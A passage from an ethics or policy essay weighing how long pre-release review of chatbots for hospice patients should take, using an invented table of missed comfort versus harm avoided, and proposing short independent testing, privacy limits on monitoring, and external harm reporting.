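An invented example shows how much the length of a review matters. Suppose 1,000 new hospice patients a month would use a chatbot, and it would comfort 200 of them and cause lasting harm to 20. Suppose also that a review would halve the rate of harm after release, but patients who die during the review would never get to use the chatbot. The last column counts the harm avoided during the review and the two years after it.

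| Length of review | Patients who miss out on comfort | Patients spared lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 100 | 250 |
| 3 months | 600 | 300 |
| 12 months | 2,400 | 480 |

In this example, a two-week review is clearly worthwhile, because it prevents more cases of lasting harm than it causes of missed comfort, and lasting harm is worse. A year-long review is much harder to defend. Compared with the two-week review, it leaves 2,300 more patients without comfort and spares 230 more from lasting harm. It would be justified only if one case of lasting harm mattered at least ten times as much as one patient's comfort, or if reviewers used the extra time to find faults that a short review would miss.

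Patients may not wait, either, since they can already use a general chatbot. Strict rules that cover only specialised products could therefore leave Arthur worse off. A company might also respond to the cost of review by banning terminally ill users in its terms of service, which would repeat the old mistake of protecting dying people by excluding them.

Monitoring conversations for harm can invade users' privacy. Someone has to read the conversations, and a patient may tell a chatbot about an affair or a crime because he thinks nobody will read it. A company would also need to ask or infer which users are dying before it could give them special protection, and that is very sensitive information for an advertiser or insurer to obtain.

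On balance, companies should adopt the safeguards an ethics committee would require, but not its whole procedure. A company that markets a chatbot to seriously ill people, or sells one to hospices, should pay for a short independent test before release. Testers using simulated patients could finish in a couple of weeks and repeat the test after each update. Longer studies can continue while patients use the product, as long as hospice staff watch the early users closely and the company can withdraw a faulty version the same day.

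A general-purpose chatbot needs different treatment because its maker usually doesn't know which users are dying. Every user should get the protections that barely inconvenience healthy people, such as a truthful answer about whether the chatbot is human and plenty of warning before the company retires a model. Users who want more protection should be able to say that they are in hospice care and name a nurse for the company to contact in an emergency, and the company should use that information for nothing else.

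Reports of serious harm should go to a body outside the company, which can compare them across products and publish what it finds. Relatives, neighbours and hospice staff should also be able to file reports, because a harmed patient may not live long enough to do so.
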